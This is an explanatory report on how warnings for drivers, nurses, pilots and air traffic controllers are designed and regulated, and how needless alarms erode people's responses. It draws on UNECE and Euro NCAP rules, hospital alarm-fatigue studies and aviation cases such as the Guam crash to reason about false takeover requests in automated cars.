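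Some drivers cannot respond to a warning. IIHS researchers examined 631 crashes in which a car had drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, for example because they were asleep or ill. A car that steers itself can help these drivers, at least briefly, while a warning may not.

### Why drivers can't switch off a takeover request

Lane warnings are an addition to ordinary driving, so a driver can switch them off and carry on, but a takeover request is part of the automation. Under UNECE's Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, the request ends only when the automation turns off or the car begins its minimum risk manoeuvre. The regulation would apparently let a carmaker offer vibration without sound, but not a purely visual request.

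A driver silences the takeover request by taking over. Waiting for the car to stop does not end the warnings, because the stopping manoeuvre has its own. After such a stop, the driver cannot use the automation again until they restart the engine.

UNECE's Regulation 171 sets similar rules for partial automation. A car must show a request when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for more than five seconds, although it can wait up to five seconds longer if it confirms that the driver isn't looking away. If the hands stay off, it must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds. A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds gets a request to look back, which becomes more intense within three seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car calls for manual control and eventually stops. If this happens more than once in a drive, the driver can't use the system again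 until the next start.

The regulation's paragraphs on these warnings include no option to mute them, but the driver can switch off the whole system at any time. The same regulation lets drivers permanently turn off the sound or vibration that announces a new speed limit. The difference makes sense because a driver who misses a change in the speed limit can still see the limit on the display, while a partly automated car depends on the driver to watch the road. The details may change, as GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposals from April 2026 to amend the requirements on detecting a disengaged driver.

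These rules protect the warning, but they don't keep drivers using the automation. Under both regulations, the system is off at the start of each drive until the driver deliberately turns it on. An annoyed driver has to make an effort to get rid of lane warnings, but can avoid the automation by leaving it off.

Dealership counts cannot detect this kind of disuse, because the automation is off in every parked car. A better measure would be the share of suitable motorway distance that each owner drives with the automation on each month, along with a record of every takeover request. If use fell after false requests but not after planned ones, annoyance with motorways or traffic in general would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would also have to ask owners why they stopped, since some might give up the automation because it brakes too hard or because they find driving more fun.

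Drivers are probably more tempted to stop using the automation at Level 2 than at Level 3. At Level 2 they have to watch the road anyway, so the system saves them less effort, and every long glance away brings a warning. At Level 3, drivers who stop using the automation also lose the chance to read or watch a film, which may make them more patient with needless takeover requests.

Using automation less is not always bad for safety. A driver who distrusts a poor system and drives attentively by hand may be safer than one who keeps using it and ignores its warnings. The loss of safety is greater with a good system, because a few false takeover requests could put a driver off automation that would have prevented crashes.

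### The argument over mandatory speed warnings

EU law now requires all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, rather than leaving the choice to buyers. The system identifies the speed limit and prompts the driver to keep to it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. New vehicle types have needed the system since 2022, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group.

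The European Commission argues that even a slightly lower speed makes crashes significantly less likely or less severe, and that the driver stays in full control. Cox and colleagues describe audible warnings as effective at reducing speeding, but in the US figures only 14% of drivers have them on, so they can do little good. This supports making such systems compulsory. Speeding drivers also endanger other people, who have no say in whether the warning is on.

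The objection is that people can be made to buy a warning system but not to heed it. If the system comes back on at every start, an unwilling driver also has to switch it off on every trip, which is about 700 times a year at two trips a day. The driver may come to do this automatically, before the car has given any warnings, and so miss the useful ones too. However, if the system keeps its last setting, a driver who switches it off after one bad day can go without its warnings for years.

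Even supporters of compulsory speed assistance disagree about whether it should use sound. The Commission's draft let carmakers choose between a light followed by a sound, a light followed by a stiffer or vibrating accelerator pedal, a stiffer pedal alone, and automatic speed control. ETSC called the sounds and the vibrating pedal "neither appropriate nor effective" and wanted carmakers to use a stiffer pedal or speed control instead, always with a light. It also wanted switching the system off to take several actions, so that drivers could clearly tell this apart from briefly overriding it, for example to overtake.

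A compulsory warning that is often wrong would teach drivers to ignore it. For its 2026 ratings, Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme that awards safety stars to new cars, checks speed-limit displays over at least 2,000 km of public road. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives points for distance if the car displays the correct limit for more than 80% of the route, so a car could earn them while displaying the wrong limit for almost 400 km on a 2,000 km route. A wrong display causes a false warning only if the displayed limit is too low and the driver exceeds it. But a driver who often hears a needless warning on the same stretch of road has a good reason to turn it off.

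### How ratings treat intrusive warnings

Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged criticism of driver assistance for annoying warnings and intrusive interventions, and said its 2026 changes were partly a response. The new ratings make warnings harder to switch off, but also reward carmakers for giving fewer of them.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points for driver monitoring only if the system turns on at the start of every journey and the driver can't turn it off with a single quick push of a button. It also rules out a setting that lets the driver make the monitor less sensitive. It counts a driver as distracted after a single glance away of three to four seconds, or after glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Warnings about a driver who is checking a mirror or the instruments earn no points, so carmakers have less reason to include these needless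 alerts. Warnings for sleep must sound more urgent than those for distraction, a form of urgency mapping.

Euro NCAP's lane-support tests include five points for "driver acceptance". According to its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), two of these depend on how the steering correction feels. The car must correct its path smoothly, and the driver must be able to overcome the correction with a turning force of about 3 newton metres. That is roughly the pull of a 1.6 kg weight on the steering wheel rim.

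The other three points go to cars that hold back support when the driver is attentive and seems to be crossing the line on purpose. The car must restore full support as soon as it detects that the driver is distracted or drowsy, and within a second if it can no longer determine the driver's state. It must not hold back support at the edge of the road or when another vehicle is approaching in the next lane. The SAVE-IT test car similarly withheld lane warnings from drivers who were facing forward, but these rules address one of its weaknesses by also requiring the monitor to detect drowsiness and sleep.

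Euro NCAP also favours vibration. If a car fails to steer itself back in the harder road-edge tests, a lane warning can still earn half the points, but only if the driver can feel it. All these criteria cover steering forces, sensors and types of signal, but not drivers' ratings of annoyance after weeks with the car, so a high score is only indirect evidence that owners will leave the system on.

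| Warning | What the driver can turn off | At the next start |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request, UN Regulation 157 | Only the automation as a whole | Automation off until the driver turns it on |
| Hands-on and eyes-on requests, UN Regulation 171 | Only the assistance system as a whole | System off until the driver turns it on |
| Sound or vibration for a new speed limit, UN Regulation 171 | The signal itself, permanently | Can stay off |
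| Visual speeding warning, Euro NCAP | The warning, but not with a single quick push | On again |
| Distraction monitoring, Euro NCAP | The system, but not with a single quick push | On again |

Euro NCAP also lets a car stay silent about distraction for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged a first distraction warning, as long as the car responds in another way. When the driver looks away, the car must be ready to give a collision warning or brake at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 120 km/h, it covers almost 7 metres in that time. This keeps some of the protection and gives the driver less reason to turn the monitor off.

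## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and what it implies for cars

Experiments on false takeover requests have lasted less than two hours per driver, but many nurses have worked for years with alarms that mostly need no action. Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alarms among people exposed to many of them, most of them needless. It drew wide attention in the United States in 2010, when the press reported a patient's death. Nobody on the unit recalled hearing the patient's low-heart-rate alarms, and government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death (Drew, Harris and colleagues, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014).

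Whether this applies to drivers depends largely on why nurses respond slowly. If constant noise makes them stop noticing alarms, a driver who gets a takeover request every few hours is unlikely to have the same problem. But if nurses have learned that alarms rarely need a response, drivers could learn the same about takeover requests, even with far fewer of them.

### How a bedside monitor produces alarms

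A monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a measurement stays above its upper limit or below its lower limit for a few seconds. Every adult patient starts with the hospital's default limits, which a nurse can then change.

In the units that Drew and colleagues studied, the default upper limit for heart rate was 130 beats a minute. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat averaged 130 to 135. The patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, including 15,433 for a fast heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. Nobody raised the limit or changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

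These monitors also did little to check one sensor against another. When a patient brushes their teeth, they can disturb the electrodes on their chest and produce a signal that looks like a deadly heart rhythm. In one such case, six of the seven electrical views of the heart appeared to show a dangerous rhythm, and the alarm sounded even though the seventh view and the blood pressure showed that the heart was beating normally.

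Nurses often look after several patients whose alarms can sound at the same time, and they must decide which to answer first, according to *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that manufacturers deliberately choose settings that allow many false alarms. Setting a low warning threshold in a car likewise accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

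### How many alarms are needless

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances against the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most ECG leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms. This makes the exact percentage an unreliable guide to other hospitals, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

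Many true alarms needed no action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, and treatment guidelines recommend drugs only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of the 168 true alarms for this rhythm were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, so staff could not safely ignore the alarm even though it rarely required action.

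Hospital researchers often ask whether an alarm was "actionable", meaning that someone intervened because of it or should have. Nonactionable alarms include both false and unnecessary ones.

### How quickly nurses respond

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the patient and the door. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

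The researchers measured how long nurses outside a patient's room took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes, and the modelled times are regression estimates.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
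|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, nurses clearly responded more slowly after more needless alarms. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after 80 or more needless alarms, but some responses took very long. Nurses answered three-quarters of the alarms in that group within almost 58 minutes each, compared with about 18 minutes in the group with the fewest needless alarms. The modelled times rise because they take these long waits into account.

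Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. The nurses may also have behaved differently on camera, and four of the 36 said being filmed made them respond faster.

Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about 1 in 235, and that the median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time the team took several other factors into account, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time.

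Nurses reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average and were slow mostly when an alarm needed no action, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. In a commentary quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, however, two nurse researchers called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

### Three explanations for a slow response

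Sensory habituation means that people notice a repeated sound less and less. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* compared it to building up a tolerance, so that "your threshold for alarms increases". If habituation is the main cause of alarm fatigue, we should expect nurses to become slower to answer every alarm with the familiar sound, including the important ones.

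Rational discounting means that people notice the alarm but judge that it probably isn't worth answering, as in the cry-wolf effect. Another nurse in the same interviews described silencing an alarm without checking it when the same one had been sounding for days. If nurses discount alarms this way, they should be slow to answer those that are usually needless but quick to answer the others.

Workload is a simpler explanation for slow responses. A nurse may hear an alarm and believe it but be busy with another patient. Patients who set off many alarms are also likely to need more care, so responses could slow as alarms increase even without alarm fatigue.

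The 2017 study is the best available test of these explanations. Nurses answered alarms for deadly heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed action, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. They took 11.7 minutes when the child's family was in the room and 6.3 minutes when they weren't, presumably because a parent could call for help. These differences suggest that nurses weighed the risk before responding.

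Workload also seems to matter. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, while those with more than two took 10.6. Discounting may also explain some of this gap, since a child with their own nurse is probably more seriously ill.

There was less evidence of habituation. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no clear effect on how quickly nurses responded. The study cannot rule out habituation over a longer period, however. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, half the time their colleagues took. Experienced nurses may have stopped noticing the alarms, or may have learned which ones they can ignore.

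The finding that nurses respond quickly to actionable alarms may also be partly circular. Under the 2015 definition, an alarm counts as actionable if it leads to an intervention, so a quick response may itself make an alarm actionable. A nurse who arrives at once may treat a problem that would have passed within ten minutes. The definition also includes alarms that should have led to action, which reduces this bias but relies on reviewers spotting them.

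An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the number of alarms, the share that are true and the difficulty of the person's other work independently. Changing the sound halfway through would also help, because a new sound should restore the response of people who had stopped noticing the old one but would do little for people who had stopped believing the alarm. There has been little work of this kind. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found only two laboratory studies. Most of the measures were questionnaires, and researchers did not agree on a definition of alarm fatigue.

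### Turning the alarm off

Anaesthetists stay beside the patient throughout an operation, so they need alarms less than a nurse in the corridor does. *APSF Stresses Use of Audible Monitor Alarms* (Stoelting, 2004) describes silencing alarms as routine, citing *Optimization of alarms* (Block, Nuutinen and Ballast, 1999), a study that aimed to make alarms less annoying. Stoelting points out that alarms may report something the anaesthetist already knows about or has caused by treating the patient.

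Silencing an alarm for these reasons is discounting rather than habituation, and it is often sensible at the time. But the alarm may still be off when circumstances change. One of the interviewed nurses described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff did not notice the drop in time. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

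Stoelting preferred to keep the steady beep of the oxygen monitor and at least one alarm of the anaesthetist's choice, instead of a "chorus" of alarms.

### Do the remedies work?

Hospitals can prevent many alarms by widening the alarm limits or adding a short delay. In Drew and colleagues' recordings, one unit used an alarm for changes in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate a poor blood supply. The clinical definition requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms were for shorter changes. Waiting a minute would have prevented nearly all of those without losing any that met the definition. This estimate comes from past recordings, not a trial.

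Trials have reduced alarm counts substantially. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a project at a children's hospital that cut initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Nurses were more satisfied and reportedly responded faster and more appropriately. The number of emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change.

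In another summary, Philips (2026) describes conditional alarm logic, which makes some alarms depend on additional conditions. It reduced daily alarms per patient by 75% in a paediatric intensive care unit and 82% in a second unit, again without an increase in emergencies. Philips makes patient monitors, so it has an interest in these results. The results suggest that hospitals can remove most alarms without obvious harm, but not that patients do better. Emergencies are rare enough that a small change in either direction could go undetected.

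Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues looked more directly at what nurses did, in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021). They gave intensive-care nurses in Iran a manual on managing alarms. They counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half were still ineffective.

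Softer sounds had mixed results. Philips redesigned its alarms to sound less harsh. *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* (2025) tested them on 77 anaesthesia staff at a Zurich hospital, before the change and again after at least four months with the new sounds. Staff rated the new sounds more pleasant than the old ones, at 2.78 out of 4 compared with 2.27, and 71% preferred them.

The staff also had to identify each alarm's priority from its sound. With the new sounds, they identified high-priority alarms more accurately (89%, up from 81%) but medium-priority ones much less accurately (62%, down from 81%), often mistaking them for low-priority ones. Softening several warnings at once can therefore blur the differences that urgency mapping depends on. The study did not measure how quickly staff responded to real alarms.

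Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, reviewed 17 studies of remedies. They count 12 that reported less alarm fatigue, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Only one of the 17 studies was a randomised trial, and only three found a statistically significant reduction. The reviewers classify seven of the 12 as having measured supposed causes of alarm fatigue, such as alarm counts and noise, and not the fatigue itself. Another of the 12, *Changes in default alarm settings and standard in-service*, describes new settings and routine staff training in its full title as not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

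In three of the studies, the total number of alarms rose. One of these tested a system that automatically withdrew alarms once the problem had resolved, which should have made the unit quieter. In the randomised trial, about half of the 93 nurses were trained to manage alarms. The trained nurses' alarm fatigue fell significantly, but the researchers measured it with a questionnaire, which cannot show whether nurses reached patients sooner. Stirner and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to recommend any particular remedy, and that researchers still need to examine how alarm fatigue affects patients.

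### From the ward to the car

Hospitals already look to cars for ideas about alarm design. Pruitt, Bocknek and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Healthcare Alarm Design and Use*, collected 356 alarm guidelines from the car, aviation and nuclear industries, and their experts judged 327 of them relevant to healthcare. But findings about how people behave are harder to transfer than general design advice, because nurses and drivers receive alarms under very different conditions.

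| Feature | Hospital nurse | Driver of a Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 187 audible alarms per bed per day in Drew and colleagues' units | One false request every 5 hours of driving in the earlier illustration |
| Who else can respond | Colleagues, and family members who can call for help | Usually nobody, though the car may be able to stop itself |
| Training | Professional training and knowledge of the patient | Often no training with the system |
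| Time available | Often minutes, but much less in a cardiac arrest | About ten seconds or less |
| Checking the alarm | May have to walk to the room | Can look up at once, but may see no reason for the request |

Needless alarms should arise in cars much as they do in hospitals. A car with separate warnings for speed, lane position, distraction and takeover resembles a patient monitor with a separate limit for each measurement, and the warnings will add up unless something coordinates them. The warnings will probably also be unevenly distributed. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports that 9% to 25% of patients cause most of the alarms on hospital wards. Similarly, a few cars with a faulty sensor, or a few badly marked stretches of motorway, could produce most of the false takeover requests. A carmaker that looked only at the average across all its cars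 could miss drivers who get several false requests a day.

The Zurich result on softer sounds should also apply to cars, because telling two similar sounds apart doesn't depend on being in a hospital. The main lesson from the remedies should apply too: fewer alarms do not guarantee a better response. A carmaker that halves its false takeover requests still has to test whether drivers take over better.

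Takeover warnings should not be delayed the way hospital alarms are. A nurse can often wait a minute to see whether a reading returns to normal, but a car at 120 km/h covers two kilometres in that time. Even a five-second delay would use up most of a seven-second takeover budget. Hospital response times are no guide either, since just under a minute is a good time for a nurse to reach the bedside, but a driver who took that long would count as not responding.

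Carmakers also shouldn't expect drivers to pick out the alarms that matter as well as the nurses did. The nurses could draw on their training, what they knew about the child and sometimes the type of alarm. A driver looking up from a film has little to judge the warning by, especially if every takeover request sounds the same.

Habituation to the sound is unlikely to be a serious problem for takeover requests alone. A driver who used the automation for an hour a day and got a false request every five hours would hear 73 in a year. In the units Drew and colleagues studied, one bed produced as many audible alarms in under ten hours. Habituation could be more of a problem if the request sounds like the car's other warnings, which come much more often.

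Discounting is the greater concern because it depends on whether alarms are usually worth answering, not only on how often they sound. No hospital study shows whether one false request a week would cause it. Drivers may be less prone to it than nurses, because only 1 in 235 of the nurses' alarms was real, compared with 1 in 11 requests in the earlier illustration, and a driver who ignores a request risks their own life. But nurses often see what happens after an alarm, whereas a driver may never learn whether a request was necessary.

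Researchers also haven't tested whether drivers respond more slowly when someone or something else could respond instead. Nurses took nearly twice as long to respond to alarms when a child's family was in the room. A driver who knows that the car will stop by itself might also feel less need to hurry. Researchers could tell only half the drivers in an experiment about the automatic stop and compare how quickly the two groups respond.

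## Nuisance alerts in aviation and what they imply for cars

Pilots and air traffic controllers get many needless alerts too, but they are trained to respond, and regulators set detailed rules for cockpit alerts. In one study, controllers kept responding to real alerts even though about half of their alerts were false. Drivers probably can't match this, because they lack the training and may not be watching the traffic. Some of aviation's design rules would still work in a car.

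### How aviation ranks and defines alerts

*14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, in force since January 2011, is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for alerts in airliners and other large aeroplanes. It ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must act. The table's last column suggests rough equivalents in a Level 3 car.

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour | Rough equivalent in a car |
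|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | At once | Red | Takeover request for an obstacle in the lane |
| Caution | At once | Later | Amber or yellow | Request to watch the road in case a takeover follows |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Message that a camera needs cleaning |

These levels show urgency, whereas the levels of a likelihood alarm show how probable the hazard is. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses.

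The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds a group of "time-critical" warnings for dangers such as nearby terrain. Each should have its own voice message or tone, because the crew has no time to work out what a general alarm means. Time-critical warnings normally take priority over all others, and the guidance recommends playing only one sound at a time.

The guidance defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert is one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the situation, even though the system is working as designed. This definition excludes false alarms, which the broader term "nuisance alarm" includes.

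Aviation's definitions depend on what caused the alert, while Lees and Lee's also depend on whether the driver can understand it. A collision warning for a roadside object on a bend is a nuisance alert by aviation's definition, whether or not the driver understands it. Engineers can use that classification to decide whether to repair the sensor or change the algorithm, but it doesn't predict how the driver will react.

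The rule requires designers to prevent unnecessary alerts and limit the harm from any that still occur. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert.

Pilots can usually acknowledge an alert and silence it, but only for that occurrence. If the alerting system fails and makes noise that interferes with flying, they must have a way to suppress it. The control must not be so easy to reach that pilots could use it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off.

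### From radio altimeters to terrain maps

Ground-proximity warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aeroplane into the ground. The FAA first required them on US airliners in 1974. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the traditional system measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter and also uses information such as the descent rate and the landing gear and flap positions. It can't give a timely warning of a sheer cliff, because it has no information about the terrain ahead. For the same reason, it could presumably give a needless alert over rising ground that the aeroplane was going to clear.

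Enhanced systems, which the FAA certified in 1997, compare the aeroplane's position and projected path with a stored terrain map. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center studied nine airline crashes and assumed that a traditional system would have given 12 to 15 seconds of warning. In seven of the nine, an enhanced system would have added more than 20 seconds.

The earlier a warning is given, the weaker the evidence for it usually is. This is much less of a problem for mountains and motorway exits, because they don't move and a system can locate them from a map.

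The map also has to be current. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008), an independent safety organisation, traced many unwanted alerts to airlines that had not updated their systems, some not since installation. Other alerts occurred because the system did not get its position directly from GPS. In aeroplanes equipped as recommended, unwanted alerts fell to less than one per 20,000 flights.

Other estimates also suggest terrain alerts are rare. FlightGlobal reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority expected about 26 per million flights, while the manufacturer Honeywell estimated up to 60 per million, based on only about 30 alerts in 500,000 flights in 2005. The UK regulator said false alarms were seven times as common as genuine warnings, so about 1 alert in 8 would be genuine. This is close to the 1 in 11 in the earlier illustration of takeover requests.

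The difference is how often people hear them. At either rate, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years would expect fewer than one terrain alert, so few pilots could learn from experience that the alerts are usually false. The UK regulator was still concerned that false alarms might slow crews' responses.

Pilots are also supposed to respond to a warning without waiting to be convinced of the danger. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Response to EGPWS* describes the recommended response as an immediate climb at maximum thrust, with a narrow exception for crews flying in visual conditions.

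Having a warning system and a procedure for responding to it doesn't guarantee that the crew will respond. In four of the nine crashes in the Volpe study, the traditional system on board should have prevented the accident. In two of these, the system had been disconnected or had malfunctioned. In the other two, the crew coordinated poorly after the warning and took no decisive action. These cases were all crashes, so they don't show how often crews respond correctly.

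### The Guam crash

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into high ground about three nautical miles from Guam's airport while approaching at night. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

Guam's minimum safe altitude warning system used radar to alert controllers when an aeroplane was too low, so that they could tell the pilots. It originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers felt they were getting many nuisance warnings, so the FAA installed software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. This left a ring one nautical mile wide and far from the airport, covering about 4% of the original area.

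FAA representatives described the change as temporary, but it had been in place for two and a half years when flight 801 crashed. FAA evaluators had recorded it in 1995 as an "informational" item that required no follow-up, and their 1997 report did not mention it.

Investigators simulated the flight with the system's original settings and found that an alert would have sounded about 64 seconds before the crash. The approach controller would have had to pass it to the tower controller, who would have had to tell the crew. The NTSB concluded that the warning would "likely" have alerted the approach controller, and that 64 seconds was enough time for the controllers to relay it and for the crew to avoid the accident.

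The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* identifies the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check the captain. Fatigue and inadequate training contributed to those failures. The report treats the missing alert as a contributing factor, citing the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and its failure to manage the system adequately.

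Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA turned to a less drastic remedy, restoring the full system with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which is still a lot, but they had the system's protection near the airport again.

People had also silenced these alerts in places other than Guam. In 1989, an airliner hit power cables near Kansas City in an area where the system was designed not to sound, to reduce false alerts. The NTSB then urged the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. After a fatal crash in Maryland in 1996, an investigator found heavy paper taped over the only altitude-warning speaker in the radar room. The aeroplane had set off four alerts, but the controllers didn't remember seeing or hearing any.

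A carmaker could make a similar mistake by blocking takeover requests on a stretch of road that produces many false ones, while letting the automation keep driving there. A driver watching a film would take the silence to mean all was well. Making the automation unavailable on that stretch until engineers fix the problem would be safer.

### Student pilots with an imperfect traffic alert

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested how a higher false-alarm rate affects responses to traffic alerts. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying. They also monitored a small traffic display, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds and an alert marked any predicted to pass within three miles.

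The basic on-off alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft for one group of 12 students. For another 12, a lower threshold gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

The cry-wolf effect appeared only in some conditions. The group with more false alarms took about a second longer to respond when the joystick task was easy, and also when the alert had three levels instead of two. Overall, the two groups' response times did not differ significantly.

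The same group was much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Its joystick errors were about 11% smaller, probably because people can spend less time checking the display when the alert misses fewer conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in sensitivity. Slower responses may have given the students more time to see how each conflict was developing.

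Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a low threshold, which produces more false alarms than misses, was justified. However, their experiment was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because the share of true alerts was similar in the two groups and so gave the second group little extra reason for doubt. With the on-off alert, 36 of 46 alerts (78%) were true in the first group and 42 of 58 (72%) in the second. About half of the aircraft were real conflicts, far more than in normal flying. The researchers warned that the effect might grow when fewer than half of alerts are true, as is likely for unplanned takeover requests.

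### Controllers at work

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in real air traffic control. They examined radar records from five facilities for 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close. They classified 47% of the alerts as false.

Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft there did not lose required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

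These were real alerts in everyday work, so the result is more relevant to long-term use than one from a simulator session. But the study covered only five facilities, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were. The study also can't show how controllers would respond if only 1 alert in 11 were true.

*Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, and that many alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same researchers, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings were unnecessary for flights en route. In the busier airspace around airports, the estimates were 44% and 61%.

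These estimates depend partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may include useful alerts that people ignored. The counts of unnecessary collision warnings in cars may have the same problem.

Needless alerts can also do harm without slowing anyone's response. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a system in which experts judged almost all of the short-term conflict alerts to be false, 313 in total. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said they reduced their awareness of the situation. These figures reflect the controllers' impressions, not measurements of their performance.

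### Why controllers kept responding

Controllers are experts, so they may recognise a serious conflict faster than a student can. But expertise could also make people more confident about ignoring alerts, so it is not a complete explanation on its own.

A more convincing explanation is that controllers were already watching the traffic. An alert interrupted the students' main task, which was to keep the cursor on target. Controllers' main task is to keep aircraft apart, so an alert often concerns two aircraft they have been following for some time. Distrusting the alert can do little harm if the controller would have acted anyway. Controllers often did act before the alert, which supports this explanation.

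The alerts were probably also easy to understand. If two aircraft were converging and one then turned away, the alert was early but had a visible reason. Many of the 47% may therefore have been closer to what Lees and Lee call unnecessary alarms than to false alarms, and the drivers in their study also kept complying after unnecessary alarms.

No experiment has separated these explanations, but the last two depend on the controller seeing the traffic. A controller is therefore more like a Level 2 driver who is watching the road than a Level 3 driver who is watching a film. The study gives some reason to expect attentive drivers to tolerate early warnings, but much less reason to expect this of drivers who have looked away.

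### How drivers differ from pilots and controllers

Airlines select their pilots and train them in simulators, while a driver may get a Level 3 car without any training in how to respond to a takeover request. Professional training also has gaps. After the Guam crash, the FAA surveyed 105 air traffic staff about the altitude-warning system. Most said their only training on it was an overview in their first course, and they disagreed about who should respond to an alert at a satellite tower.

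Pilots usually have a colleague who can notice a missed alert or question a bad decision. This safeguard failed in the Guam crash, where neither of the other two crew members effectively cross-checked the captain. A driver may be alone, and a passenger may not understand a takeover request. In a car, the best substitute is automation that keeps steering during the request and can stop the car if the driver does nothing.

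The standard response to a terrain warning is to climb, which works because climbing is nearly always safe. Drivers have no equivalent, since braking hard or changing lanes can cause a crash, but they can always safely look up and take hold of the wheel before deciding what to do. Drivers could learn to do this by habit, so that their first response depends less on whether they believe the takeover request.

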